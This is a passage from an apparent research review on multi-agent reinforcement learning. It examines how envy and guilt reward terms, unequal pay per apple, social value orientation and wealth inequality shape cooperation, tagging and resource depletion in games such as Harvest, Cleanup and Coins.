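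The same condition therefore applies to overuse. In the plus-shaped patch with three apples left, the future harvest is worth ten apples today. If two agents would share that harvest equally, an agent that strips the patch gains three apples but gives up five, for a net loss of two, and its neighbour loses five. A selfish agent should therefore not strip the patch. If the agent is at least three points behind and both earn one point per apple, envy makes stripping worthwhile once α exceeds 2/3. If the agent earns 0.5 points per apple and its neighbour earns 1.5, they lose 1 and 7.5 points, and the threshold falls to about 0.15, provided the agent is far enough behind that stripping doesn't close the gap. A lower reward per apple thus makes an envious agent much more likely to ruin the patch, though it wouldn't change a selfish agent's decision.

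### Two small games where envy changes behaviour

In the game Take apples, an agent can press a button to delete a richer neighbour's apples. The agent loses none of its own apples by pressing, so c is close to zero and any positive α should be enough to make it press. As the formula predicts, Hughes and colleagues found that selfish agents left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so.

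This is the clearest demonstration that a reward term comparing an agent's earnings with others' can lead a trained agent to do damage without any material gain. But the apples belonged to the neighbour, so the agent that pressed the button lost nothing it would have eaten itself. A test of whether envy leads agents to damage a *shared* resource would need a button that removes the apples from both rooms.

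Guilt had the opposite effect in two companion games. In one, the richer agent could press a button that added apples to the poorer agent's room. In the other, the button sent away all of the richer agent's own uneaten apples. Agents with a guilt term pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents in both games, although in the second this could only reduce their own harvest.

Envy can help agents learn to take turns. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) had pairs of agents choose repeatedly between a high reward and a low one. If both chose the same reward, neither got anything. One agent could always get the high reward, or the two could take turns. Selfish agents reliably learned to take turns in the simpler version of the game, but only with suitable settings and more than 100,000 rounds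 of training. Envious agents (α = 0.5, β = 0) learned it sooner, and turn-taking also appeared in a version where selfish agents had struggled.

The condition for damage suggests why. An agent stuck with the low reward can go for the high one and force a tie, which costs it the low reward and costs its rival the high one. If the high reward is large enough, envy makes the tie worthwhile, and the better-off agent can no longer count on getting the high reward every time. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla didn't test this explanation, but they did see some pairs tie over and over again. (Their agents compare the sum of the last two rewards, so each gap counts about twice and the weight of 0.5 acts more like 1.)

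### Comparing rewards over time

The Fehr–Schmidt formula assumes that everybody gets paid at the same moment. In Harvest, one agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later, and a comparison made at each step would show the two agents taking turns at being rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

eᵢᵗ = γλ · eᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

The total eᵢᵗ is agent i's smoothed reward at step t. It consists of the new reward rᵢᵗ plus the previous total multiplied by γλ, where γ is the usual discount factor and λ is a number that sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent's reward for learning at step t is then

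uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

(A misprint in the published version makes the last term compare agent j with itself.) Each agent observes every other agent's smoothed reward at every step. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that agents could rarely have this information outside a simulation, because they could see what others do but not how rewarding it is for them.

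Smoothing increases the effect of the weights. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to an agent's total on the step when the agent eats it, 0.9 on the next step, 0.81 on the one after, and so on, for a sum of 10. An agent that trails the eater incurs the envy penalty on each of those steps. One apple therefore counts about ten times, and the threshold for destroying apples under unequal reward drops from 0.5 to about 0.05.

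This also explains how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can affect behaviour. In a single round, an agent that is ahead of everyone still gains 0.95 from eating another apple. The repeated penalty cancels about half of the apple's value when γλ is 0.9, and all of it when γλ is 0.95. At that higher value, a slightly larger weight could stop an agent from eating at all.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

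Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest included the beam that takes 50 points from its target and one from the shooter. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Fewer apples grow as the river gets dirtier, and none grow above a certain level of waste. The river starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans it. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps agents away from the apples.

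The guilt penalty helped most in Cleanup, and the envy penalty helped most in Harvest. When all five agents in a Cleanup group had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return was much higher than that of selfish agents. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy led to far more apples eaten and a more sustainable harvest, while guilt brought only a small improvement.

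One envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples in Harvest, but guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it. Otherwise, agents without guilt could leave the cleaning to those with it.

Guilt restrains the agent that has it, because an agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them and immediately loses reward. It can reduce this loss by cleaning, since clean water lets apples grow for the others to eat. In Harvest, it is less clear how an agent can reduce its guilt, because its lead depends on which agents happen to be near apples, and this changes quickly.

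Envy changes other agents' behavior by giving the envious agent a reason to fine them. With α = 5 and five agents, an envious agent that trails one other agent by four points loses five points of reward on every step. It loses only one point by imposing a fine, which closes the gap immediately. The effect also lasts, since with γλ at 0.9, a fine of 50 takes 38 steps to fade to less than one point. The agents furthest ahead have usually just eaten a lot, so the fines mostly hit agents that overharvest, which then learn to eat more slowly. In Cleanup, fining an agent that eats too much doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

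When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that comparing rewards with others works as an early warning. A learner can easily connect eating an apple with an immediate penalty, but it has trouble connecting it with a bare patch hundreds of steps later.

Envious agents preserved the apples in Harvest, but their fines wiped out much of the gain. Each fine destroys 51 points in total, as much as the group would earn from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" for this reason. By the definition of costly damage, the envious agents were doing damage throughout, because they reduced other agents' returns, even though the resource benefited.

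That benefit depends on all agents receiving the same reward per apple. When every apple is worth one point, the agents with the most points have eaten the most apples. When rewards differ, an agent that earns 1.5 points per apple and eats five has 7.5 points, while one that earns 0.5 per apple and eats ten has 5. An envious agent would have more reason to fine the first, although it has eaten half as much. The envious agent would then be punishing others for high rewards per apple, and the link between being fined and overharvesting would weaken or even reverse.

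### Later tests

Other researchers later used inequity-averse agents as a comparison for their own methods, and the agents did much worse in Harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trained pairs of agents. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) used groups of four and five, and Mohamed and colleagues used groups of seven in Harvest and five in Cleanup. The table gives the group's reward, with Wei and colleagues' results converted to a full 1,000-step episode.

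| Experiment | Game and number of agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Harvest, 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi | Harvest, 4 | 622 | 495 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Harvest, 7 | 211 | −1,935 |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi | Cleanup, 5 | 484 | 432 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup, 5 | 248 | 964 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about envy. Wei and colleagues' pairs stripped the map of apples with or without a comparison term, but the selfish pair already divided its apples almost equally (an equality of 0.99), so the term had hardly any gap to act on. Wei and colleagues also trained each kind of agent in Harvest from only one random starting point. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's figures are for agents with the guilt term alone, which had done little in Harvest in the original experiments too. Their results also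 depended on the learning algorithm, since all the methods they compared did about equally well in Harvest when they switched to PPO.

With seven agents, the group's return averaged −1,935 per episode. Agents can lose points in this game only through the beam, and each hit takes 51 points from the group, so that return means at least 38 hits per episode on average. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent averse to being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead, and that when it can see the others' true rewards, it sees a gap at every step.

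However, the average is very uncertain. Its 95% interval over eight training runs is ± 4,576 points, which suggests that a few runs with heavy firing account for most of the loss. Mohamed and colleagues also report a more consistent measure, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which is close to zero when most agents earn nothing. It was about 30 for selfish agents and 0.2 ± 0.1 for inequity-averse ones, so most of the inequity-averse agents may have earned almost nothing even in the runs without much firing. These agents used the inequity-aversion weights that had done best in preliminary runs.

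In the paper's own variant, agents estimate each other's rewards from what they see and consider what each can expect to earn next. These agents have a weaker envy penalty, chosen from preliminary runs. They kept harvesting and had little reason to fire, and the group earned 271, though its poorest member got almost nothing. This fits the idea that heavy envy causes the fighting, but the two kinds of agent differ in more than the strength of the envy penalty.

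In Cleanup, the evidence that guilt helps is mixed. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents earned almost four times as much as selfish ones, and their poorest member earned 96 points instead of 5. But Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi found a slight loss, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a version with four agents. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. When Mohamed and colleagues used a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents stopped eating, as the arithmetic on smoothing suggests they would. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too.

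None of these groups tried to repeat the original experiment exactly, and they changed the map, the number of agents or the algorithm. Even so, the only evidence that envy protects the apples in Harvest comes from the 2018 paper. Envious agents fired at each other in both the 2018 and the 2026 experiments.

In Wei and colleagues' own method, each agent maximises a mixture of its own return and the other's, with an adjustable preference for equality. The pair earned 720 in Harvest and kept the apples growing to the end. Giving more weight to the other's return helped a great deal. Strengthening the preference for equality made no significant difference over most of its range, and even an extreme setting, tested with five agents, didn't fully prevent the decline. An agent that gains from its neighbour's apples has a reason to leave some, but one that is rewarded only for a small gap between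 their returns can do just as well when no apples are left.

### Weighting others by their effect on the environment

An inequity-averse agent treats two others with the same reward alike, even if one cleaned the river and the other only ate. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi tried to correct this by multiplying each other agent's smoothed reward by that agent's "environmental impact", a number between 0 and 1, before comparing rewards. If agents i and j have both earned 10 points and j's impact is 0.5, agent i treats j as having earned 5 and receives a guilt penalty for being five points ahead.

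To estimate the impact, each agent trains a neural network to predict the main features of what it will see next from what it sees now and every agent's actions. It then repeats the prediction with agent j removed from the network's inputs. Agent j's impact is larger when the two predictions are further apart. An agent that only walks around changes little, one that eats an apple changes more, and one that cleans the river changes the most.

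With this weighting, the guilt-averse agents earned 663 in Cleanup and 686 in Harvest, more than either the selfish agents or the ordinary inequity-averse ones. In Harvest, they earned about 10% more than the selfish agents across five training runs.

The impact measure records how much an agent changes the environment, but not whether the change is good or bad. An agent that strips a patch has a large impact, and so does one that cleans a river. Multiplying another agent's reward by its impact can only shrink that reward, so an idle agent arouses less envy than either a destructive or a helpful agent with the same earnings. To direct envy at agents that harm the resource, the formula would need a signed impact that distinguishes harm from benefit.

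### Spite that lets a resource recover

*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that spite can also protect a resource without any comparison term in the players' rewards. The players follow fixed strategies rather than being trained, and successful strategies spread through the population by selection and occasional mutation.

In the model, one player owns a renewable resource and needs another to help harvest it. The owner offers either half of the harvest or only 5%, and the helper demands either half or 5%. They fail to agree only if the owner offers 5% and the helper demands half, and then neither gets anything. The researchers count this as spite, since each player gives up a gain and deprives the other of one. The resource is either plentiful or depleted, and it yields a smaller harvest when depleted.

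The outcome depends on how fast the resource grows. Fair deals were common and spite was rare when the resource grew fast enough to recover from depletion whatever the players did. A slow-growing resource recovers only if the players fail to agree, and after 100,000 generations, spite was very common when such a resource was depleted. The failed deals let it recover, and the players then often split the larger harvest fairly, which depleted it again.

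Refusing to harvest can leave both players better off. Suppose a depleted resource yields a fraction n of the full harvest, and the players split every harvest equally. If they always agree, the resource stays depleted and each gets n/2 of a full harvest per round. If they refuse to harvest whenever it is depleted, each gets nothing in one round and 1/2 in the next, an average of 1/4 per round. Refusing is therefore better for both if n is below 1/2 and they expect to keep playing for long enough. They give up a harvest now for a larger one later, as an agent in Harvest does when it leaves the last three apples in a patch.

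So "spite" in this model is very different from the envy that made agents press the button in Take apples. The players' success depends only on their own rewards, and refusing a deal leaves the resource untouched. The model also assumes that every failed deal restores the resource. In Harvest, agents can't veto a neighbour's harvest. The closest they can come is to remove the neighbour with the beam, which gives the apples time to regrow only if the shooter doesn't eat them.

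## When agents are paid differently for the same act

When researchers have trained agents that receive different rewards per apple in one group, the agents have behaved differently, and in one experiment those that received less per apple were more aggressive. In theory, the reward per apple shouldn't affect an agent's behaviour when apples are its only source of reward. To interpret that result, we need to know why it shouldn't and what can make it matter anyway.

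### The scaling argument

Suppose a programmer multiplies everything agent i earns by a positive number k and leaves the other agents' rewards alone. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of the others. Whatever those policies are, the value of every policy open to agent i changes by the same factor:

V′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = k · Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

The agent's best response to the others therefore stays the same, and so do the game's Nash equilibria. A game that was a social dilemma remains one, because multiplying R, P, S and T by k doesn't change their order. Adding a constant to the agent's reward on every step also makes no difference if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts.

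The argument holds only if k multiplies everything, including penalties. In the version of Harvest that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent loses one point each time it fires the beam. Suppose a hit lets the shooter eat 1.5 apples that it would otherwise have missed. The hit brings in 2.25 points at 1.5 points per apple, but only 0.75 at 0.5 points per apple, which is less than the point lost by firing. The 50-point penalty for being hit is also harsher for low-paid agents, since it equals 100 apples at the lower rate and about 33 at the higher one. Fixed penalties should therefore make low-paid agents less aggressive and easier to deter.

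The argument also fails if the agents' rewards include a comparison term, because increasing only one agent's reward changes the gap between them. Envy can then give the agent with less reward a reason to destroy apples that both would have eaten.

The last exception arises during learning, because the argument is about the best policy, which an agent may not have reached yet. In the simplest case, an agent keeps its Q estimates in a table that starts at zero. Halving every reward then halves every estimate at every stage of training, so the action with the highest estimate stays the same. But agents in Harvest use neural networks, which start with small random estimates that don't shrink when rewards do. Suppose walking towards an apple is worth 0.2 apples more than firing the beam, but the untrained network rates firing 0.15 points higher. Halfway through correcting this error, an agent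 that gets 1.5 points per apple rates walking 0.075 points higher, while an agent that gets 0.5 still rates firing 0.025 points higher. Both agents eventually learn to prefer walking, but the one with the lower reward wastes more shots before it does.

(It could also go the other way. Some training methods adjust the network by steps of about the same size whatever the size of the error, and then the high-paid agent, whose estimates have further to travel, is the slower one.)

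The effect of unequal reward also depends on how the agent explores. If it acts at random on a fixed share of steps, its reward doesn't affect what it does on those steps. A softmax rule instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its estimated value. When one action is worth one apple more than another, a softmax learner that gets 1.5 points per apple picks the better one 82% of the time, and a learner that gets 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Many algorithms that adjust the policy directly add an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, so that the agent doesn't settle on a habit too early. Halving an agent's other rewards while leaving the bonus alone has the same effect as doubling the bonus. Some programmers also clip rewards at 1 to keep training stable, which reduces 1.5 points per apple to 1 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

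### Two rates of pay in Harvest and Coins

Demir and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. In Harvest, five of their ten agents got 0.5 points per apple and the other five got 1.5. They chose these rates to make the difference visible without disrupting training. They trained the agents for five million steps, or 5,000 episodes, and repeated each experiment ten times.

Their other game, Coins, has a red agent and a blue agent, and red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. The unequal version multiplies the high-paid agent's gains and losses by 1.5 and the low-paid agent's by 0.5, so the scaling argument applies exactly.

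Unequal pay made no visible difference to how plain independent learners behaved in Coins. They picked up every coin they could reach, whatever its colour, and their average return went to zero, as the payoffs imply. For every two coins the low-paid agent takes, it earns one point, but it loses one point because its partner takes a coin of its colour in the meantime. The high-paid agent gains three points and loses three in the same way.

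Average return does not reliably show which agent is stealing in this version. When the high-paid agent takes the low-paid agent's coin, the pair gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, the same as if the owner had picked it up. The pair loses 2.5 points when the low-paid agent steals from the high-paid one. Demir and colleagues therefore also measured what proportion of the coins each agent took were its own colour.

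In Harvest, the plain learners depleted the apples, as equally paid agents do. They also tagged each other increasingly often, and the low-paid agents did more of the tagging.

This would be the first sign that low reward makes agents aggressive, if the lower reward caused it. Demir and colleagues show the difference as training curves with 95% intervals, but they don't state its size or test it. They also trained groups with equal rewards to check that inequity aversion and social value orientation worked as intended there, but they didn't compare the plain learners in those groups with the plain learners in unequal groups. Their results therefore show which agents in an unequal group tag more, but not whether an unequal group tags more, or ruins more apples, than an equal one.

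### Incentive or artefact?

The paper's appendix lists no penalty for firing the beam. A fixed penalty would make agents with lower rewards fire less. Plain learners can't respond to the difference in reward itself.

The low-paid agents therefore have the same incentives as the high-paid. The game may still have equilibria in which one type tags more than the other. But for every equilibrium in which the low-paid agents do most of the tagging, there is a matching one in which the high-paid agents do, because swapping the rates changes nobody's best response. Incentives alone can't explain why the low-paid agents tagged more, so the explanation must be chance or the way the agents learn.

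Lower pay may have affected how the low-paid agents learned, because their rewards were a third the size but all ten agents used the same learning rate (0.00005) and neural network design. Random exploration can't explain a difference between the two types, because both acted at random on the same share of steps, which fell from 80% to 10% over the first million steps. With five possible actions, the remaining 10% amounts to about 20 random shots per agent in each episode.

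The agents in Perolat and colleagues' study stopped firing the tagging beam early in training. A low-reward agent would take longer to stop, because it loses only a third as many points per wasted step and so has a weaker signal that firing is useless. The weaker signal would also make it slower to discover later that tagging can increase its reward. This explanation, which nobody has tested, therefore predicts extra tagging by low-reward agents early in training rather than throughout.

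A simple control would show whether tagging depends on inequality or on the size of the reward. One group would be trained with all ten agents earning 0.5 per apple, and another with all ten earning 1.5. If the first group tags more, the cause is the size of the reward rather than inequality. A second test would divide each agent's reward by its own rate before the learning algorithm uses it. Plain learners don't compare themselves with others, so unequal reward is only a difference in units for them. After the division, all ten would receive identical numbers for identical acts, and any lasting difference between the types should disappear.

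### Adding envy to unequal pay

The inequity-averse agents in Harvest had an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05. By the condition for damage, a low-paid agent with that envy weight gains from an act that leaves every agent with one apple fewer. Yet the low-paid agents stopped moving altogether instead of stripping the map. The high-paid agents collected the remaining apples, and their harvest lasted well into the episode.

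Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty on the low-paid agents for falling behind, but the size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because eating would have reduced it. Ignoring the smoothing of rewards, an apple is worth 0.5 points to a low-paid agent that trails all five high-paid ones, plus 0.83 for narrowing the gaps. A perfect learner with this reward function would therefore eat more eagerly than a selfish one. More likely, the penalties from other agents' meals, over which the low-paid agents had little control, were so large that they obscured the effects of the agents' own actions and made those effects hard to learn. The agents compare smoothed rewards that fade by about 11% per step. If each high-paid agent eats an apple every 20 steps, an idle low-paid agent loses about 1.1 points per step, or 23 points in the time it takes a high-paid agent to find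 one apple.

In the one experiment that combined envy with unequal pay in Harvest, the agents with an incentive to destroy the resource withdrew from it, and the apples lasted longer. Fewer agents were picking, as with tagging in the DeepMind experiment.

In Coins, with much smaller weights (0.05 for envy and 0.1 for guilt), inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but it worked less well for the high-paid agent. Envy gives the low-paid agent a motive to take the other's coins. When the low-paid agent is behind, picking up its own coin narrows the gap by 0.5 points, while taking the other's narrows it by 3.5.

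### Social value orientation

Demir and colleagues also tested social value orientation, in a form that McKee and colleagues introduced for learning agents in 2020. It replaces the gap between rewards with an angle. Let eᵢ be agent i's smoothed reward and e₋ᵢ the average smoothed reward of the others. Then

θᵢ = arctan(e₋ᵢ / eᵢ)

and the agent learns from the reward

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θᵢ|

where θ* is a target angle and w sets how much the agent loses for missing it. At 45°, the agent earns exactly as much as the others do on average. Demir and colleagues set the target to 45° for everyone, so an agent loses reward whenever it is ahead or behind.

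Suppose all ten agents in Harvest eat equally often, which gives the low-paid agents a smoothed reward of 1 and the high-paid agents 3. The other nine agents average 2.11 for a low-paid agent, so its angle is 65°, which is 20° too high. A high-paid agent's angle is 32°, which is 13° too low. Every agent therefore loses reward, although all ten behaved identically. With the researchers' weight of 0.02 per degree, a low-paid agent loses 0.39 points on each step, nearly as much as it earns from an apple.

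An agent can reduce the loss by tagging another agent, especially a high-paid one. A tagged agent earns nothing for 25 steps, and its smoothed reward falls by 94% over that time. Tagging a high-paid agent brings the shooter's angle about 4° closer to the goal, compared with about 1° for a low-paid agent.

The results fit this calculation. Both types tagged equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-paid agents targeted the high-paid ones because doing so narrowed the gap.

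The evidence for aiming is indirect, however. The researchers counted how many hits each type made and how long each type was out of play, but not who hit whom. If the high-paid agents take most of the hits, the low-paid agents may be aiming at them, or the high-paid agents may be hitting one another. The high-paid agents may also be easier to hit because they spend more time among the apples. Demir and colleagues similarly attribute the low peace score in the inequity-averse groups to the low-paid agents staying away from the apples. A table of shooters and targets would distinguish these possibilities.

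If the low-paid agents were aiming at the high-paid ones, this is the clearest case so far of unequal pay turning trained agents against better-paid ones. Removing a high-paid agent still differs from damaging the resource, because it also leaves more apples for the shooter. The groups with a social value orientation had higher returns and more peace than the inequity-averse groups.

### Judging each agent by its own range

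Demir and colleagues argue that both comparison terms are flawed because they treat a difference in pay as a difference in behaviour. Their example is two prisoners who can each stay loyal to the other (cooperate) or betray him (defect). The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to his sentence whatever the two choose.

| Choices (first, second) | Years, first | Years, second | Rescaled, first | Rescaled, second |
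| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the second defects | −3 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first defects | 0 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the second prisoner betrays the first and gets the best result open to him. He still serves two years longer than the first, so if both were inequity-averse, he would feel envy and the first prisoner would feel guilt. The rescaled columns put each prison sentence on a scale from 0, the worst that prisoner could get, to 1, the best. On this scale, the second prisoner is ahead of the first.

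In the games, the agents' smoothed rewards take the place of the sentences:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that agent i has reached so far. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by k, or adding a constant to its smoothed reward, leaves êᵢ unchanged. Rescaling therefore removes from the comparison the kinds of difference that, according to the scaling argument, shouldn't affect behaviour. Only the comparison uses the rescaled values, and the agents still learn from their ordinary, unequal rewards for apples, as Demir and colleagues make clear in the conference version of the paper.

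However, an agent's past rewards are a doubtful measure of how much it could earn. Suppose one agent has kept another out of a rich room for the whole episode. The excluded agent's smoothed reward has never risen above 1, while the other agent's has reached 5. After rescaling, both rewards count as 1 when each agent is at its own maximum, so the inequality no longer shows. Rescaling would have worked badly on the DeepMind maps with walls, where inequality arose in this way.

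The researchers also gave each type of agent its own multiplier for the comparison term, on the principle that agents with an advantage or a larger effect on the environment should care more about others. In Harvest with inequity aversion, the multiplier was 4 for low-paid agents and 6 for high-paid ones, although both types affect the patch equally when they eat an apple. In Coins, it was 4 for the low-paid agent and 12 for the high-paid one, even though the low-paid agent's thefts do three times as much harm. The researchers set these numbers by hand and suggest that agents could learn them in future.

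The other change limits what each agent knows about the others' rewards. An agent learns the rescaled rewards of those within its view, an area of 11 by 11 squares, instead of always knowing everyone's smoothed reward. For the rest, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see, so information spreads through the group with some delay.

With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster than with the original methods. In Harvest, the low-paid inequity-averse agents went back to collecting apples, and both types tagged less. Among agents with a social value orientation, high-paid agents no longer spent more time out of play than low-paid ones, and the harvest lasted longer.

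The rates of pay were the same before and after, so unequal pay wasn't enough to cause the freezing or the apparent targeting. How the agents compared themselves with others made the difference. It is less clear that rescaling was responsible for the change, because the researchers altered the comparison, the multipliers and the flow of information without testing each separately.

Both games also had a version with equal pay and unequal abilities. In Coins, one agent had a handicap: after it took its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for 25 steps. Plain learners stole from each other anyway, and the partner then took most of those coins, so the agent with the handicap earned less. In Harvest, five agents had a wider beam. Inequity aversion improved returns, peace and sustainability there, but it widened the differences between the types, which the modified version removed.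 The scaling argument does not apply to these differences in ability.

### When agents prefer different berries

In Demir and colleagues' games, one agent is worse off than another, but rewards for the same act can also differ without leaving any agent worse off overall. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes 24 agents trained in Allelopathic Harvest, a game with 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent earns two points for a berry of its favourite colour and one for any other, so two agents may earn different amounts for eating a red berry.

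The agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and the more berries share a colour, the faster they ripen. The group eats most when the whole map is one colour. Every agent earns more from any single colour than from a mixture, but which colour pays best differs between agents. Agents can also tag each other, which removes the tagged agent for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps.

Köster and colleagues compared four settings:

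| Berries at the start | Preferences | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All yellow | All 24 prefer yellow | Largest harvest |
| All yellow | Four groups of six, each with its own favourite | Equally large harvest, no tagging or replanting |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | All 24 prefer yellow | Smaller harvest |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | Four groups of six | Smallest harvest, more tagging than with one group |

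The second row is a test of unequal reward for the same act, although the researchers didn't present it as one. On a yellow map, the six agents that prefer yellow get two points per berry and the other eighteen get one. The agents are plain learners with no comparison term. The eighteen didn't attack the six or replant the map, and the group ate the maximum possible number of berries.

Replanting would have gained these agents almost nothing. Suppose the chance of ripening grew with the cube of a colour's share of the map. An agent that replanted 5% of the berries would cut the ripening rate of the yellow ones by 14%, and its own colour would ripen at about a ten-thousandth of the full rate. Under the condition Köster and colleagues derive, replanting would be worthwhile only if the agent's favourite berry gave over 1,000 times the reward of a yellow one, and it gives twice the reward. Tagging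 also made little sense, because there were plenty of berries for all.

In Allelopathic Harvest, a two-to-one difference in reward led to no fighting when food was abundant. This makes it less likely that the extra tagging by low-reward agents in Harvest reflects how plain learners generally respond to low reward.

Different preferences did harm the groups when agents could choose which colour to plant. On a mixed map, four groups with different favourites tagged more and ate less than a single group did. In a further control, agents that earned the same for every berry concentrated the map on fewer colours than the divided groups did, so their berries ripened faster and they earned more. The harm came from a conflict over what to plant. An agent replants another group's berries to get more of its own colour, and slows the ripening of the other group's colour as a by-product.

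Disabling the tagging beam helped the divided groups settle on one colour, whereas in the DeepMind version of Harvest it made the apples run out sooner. The difference makes sense because plants in the berry game ripen again however many berries the agents eat, so tagging protects nothing and only gets in the way of planting.

Two other experiments varied the strength of the preferences. In one, 16 agents earned two points for their favourite berry, and the researchers raised the reward that a minority of eight earned for a different berry. When it was very high, the minority shifted the map towards its own colour. This is consistent with the scaling argument, because only one kind of berry became more valuable to the minority, which changed the balance between planting and eating.

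The other experiment is closer to unequal pay within a team. Each of three groups of eight agents had a favourite berry colour. In two groups, every member earned three points for a berry of that colour. In the third, members earned between two and five points, with the same average of three. Köster and colleagues expected the varied group to do better, because the members earning the most might start planting first and lead the others to follow. Over six runs, the uniform groups were generally more successful at spreading their colour. The researchers suggest that a group's members have to act together to reach the size at which their colour starts to spread quickly.

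The learning algorithm could again explain part of the effect. These agents had a fixed entropy bonus with a weight of 0.003, which has more influence when the reward is two than when it is five. The member with the highest reward would then follow its preference more consistently than the member with the lowest, apart from any effect of their different incentives.

### Unequal starting wealth

In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (2021), Merhej, Santos and colleagues gave agents unequal wealth instead of unequal pay. In their game, groups of six decide whether to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short of a target, a disaster strikes with some probability and each member loses 70% of what it has left. A fifth of the 200 agents are rich and together own half of the wealth, so each rich agent is four times as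 wealthy as a poor one.

An agent that contributes gives a tenth of its wealth. When average wealth is 1, a rich agent gives 0.25 and a poor one gives 0.0625, and the group's target is 0.3. One rich and one poor contributor are enough to reach it, while a group of six poor agents needs five contributors.

An agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth, so losing a given fraction of that wealth, such as 10% or 70%, reduces the reward equally for rich and poor agents. Both get the same reward for the same act and outcome, and they differ only in how much their contributions help bring that outcome about.

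Groups drawn from the unequal population reached the target less often than groups where everyone had average wealth. Rich agents learned to contribute 60 to 80% of the time, and poor agents 40 to 50%. When Merhej and colleagues raised the risk of disaster, the rich agents contributed more, but the poor agents hardly responded. The researchers explain that a poor agent's contribution covers only about a fifth of the target, so the agent seldom sees its contribution make a difference.

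Some of the loss would occur even if inequality changed nobody's behaviour. If every agent contributes 62% of the time, groups with equal wealth reach the target 85% of the time, and groups from the unequal population reach it 63% of the time. About a quarter of the groups from the unequal population contain only poor agents. When the risk was 0.3, poor agents learned to contribute 41% of the time, and at that rate a group of only poor agents reaches the target less than 5% of the time.

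Merhej and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, assuming that all agents of the same wealth follow the same policy. Whenever the game is a real dilemma, the rich agents in this equilibrium always contribute and the poor ones contribute at most 40% of the time. The learned policies put more of the burden on the poor than this equilibrium does, so it would be a mistake to read the poor agents' behaviour as a protest.

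The researchers repeated the experiment with rewards equal to the wealth gained or lost, so a poor agent had a quarter as much at stake as a rich one. The size of the rewards could have mattered because the agents chose by a softmax rule. Overall cooperation was slightly lower, but inequality had about the same relative effect. A later article by Merhej, Santos and colleagues, *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*, reports that cooperation can also suffer when agents differ in how they judge the risk.

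A poor agent in this game can fail to protect the common good, but it has no way to attack it.

### Actions that only do damage

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have both trained agents on different rewards for the same act and given them an action whose only effect is to damage the shared resource, though separate experiments have done each.

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents take on jobs to earn the energy they need to survive. In one experiment, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job, so that nobody who attempted it would earn anything. Only one agent did this, four times, and it had no clear effect on anyone's survival. The experiment tested whether agents would sabotage jobs at all, not whether agents who earned less would do it more.

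In the Territory games, two beam hits permanently destroy a piece of a rival's property. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports that each claimed piece earns its owner one point every 100 steps on average, starting 100 steps after the claim. Only the owner earns points from a claimed piece, so destroying it damages private property rather than a shared resource.

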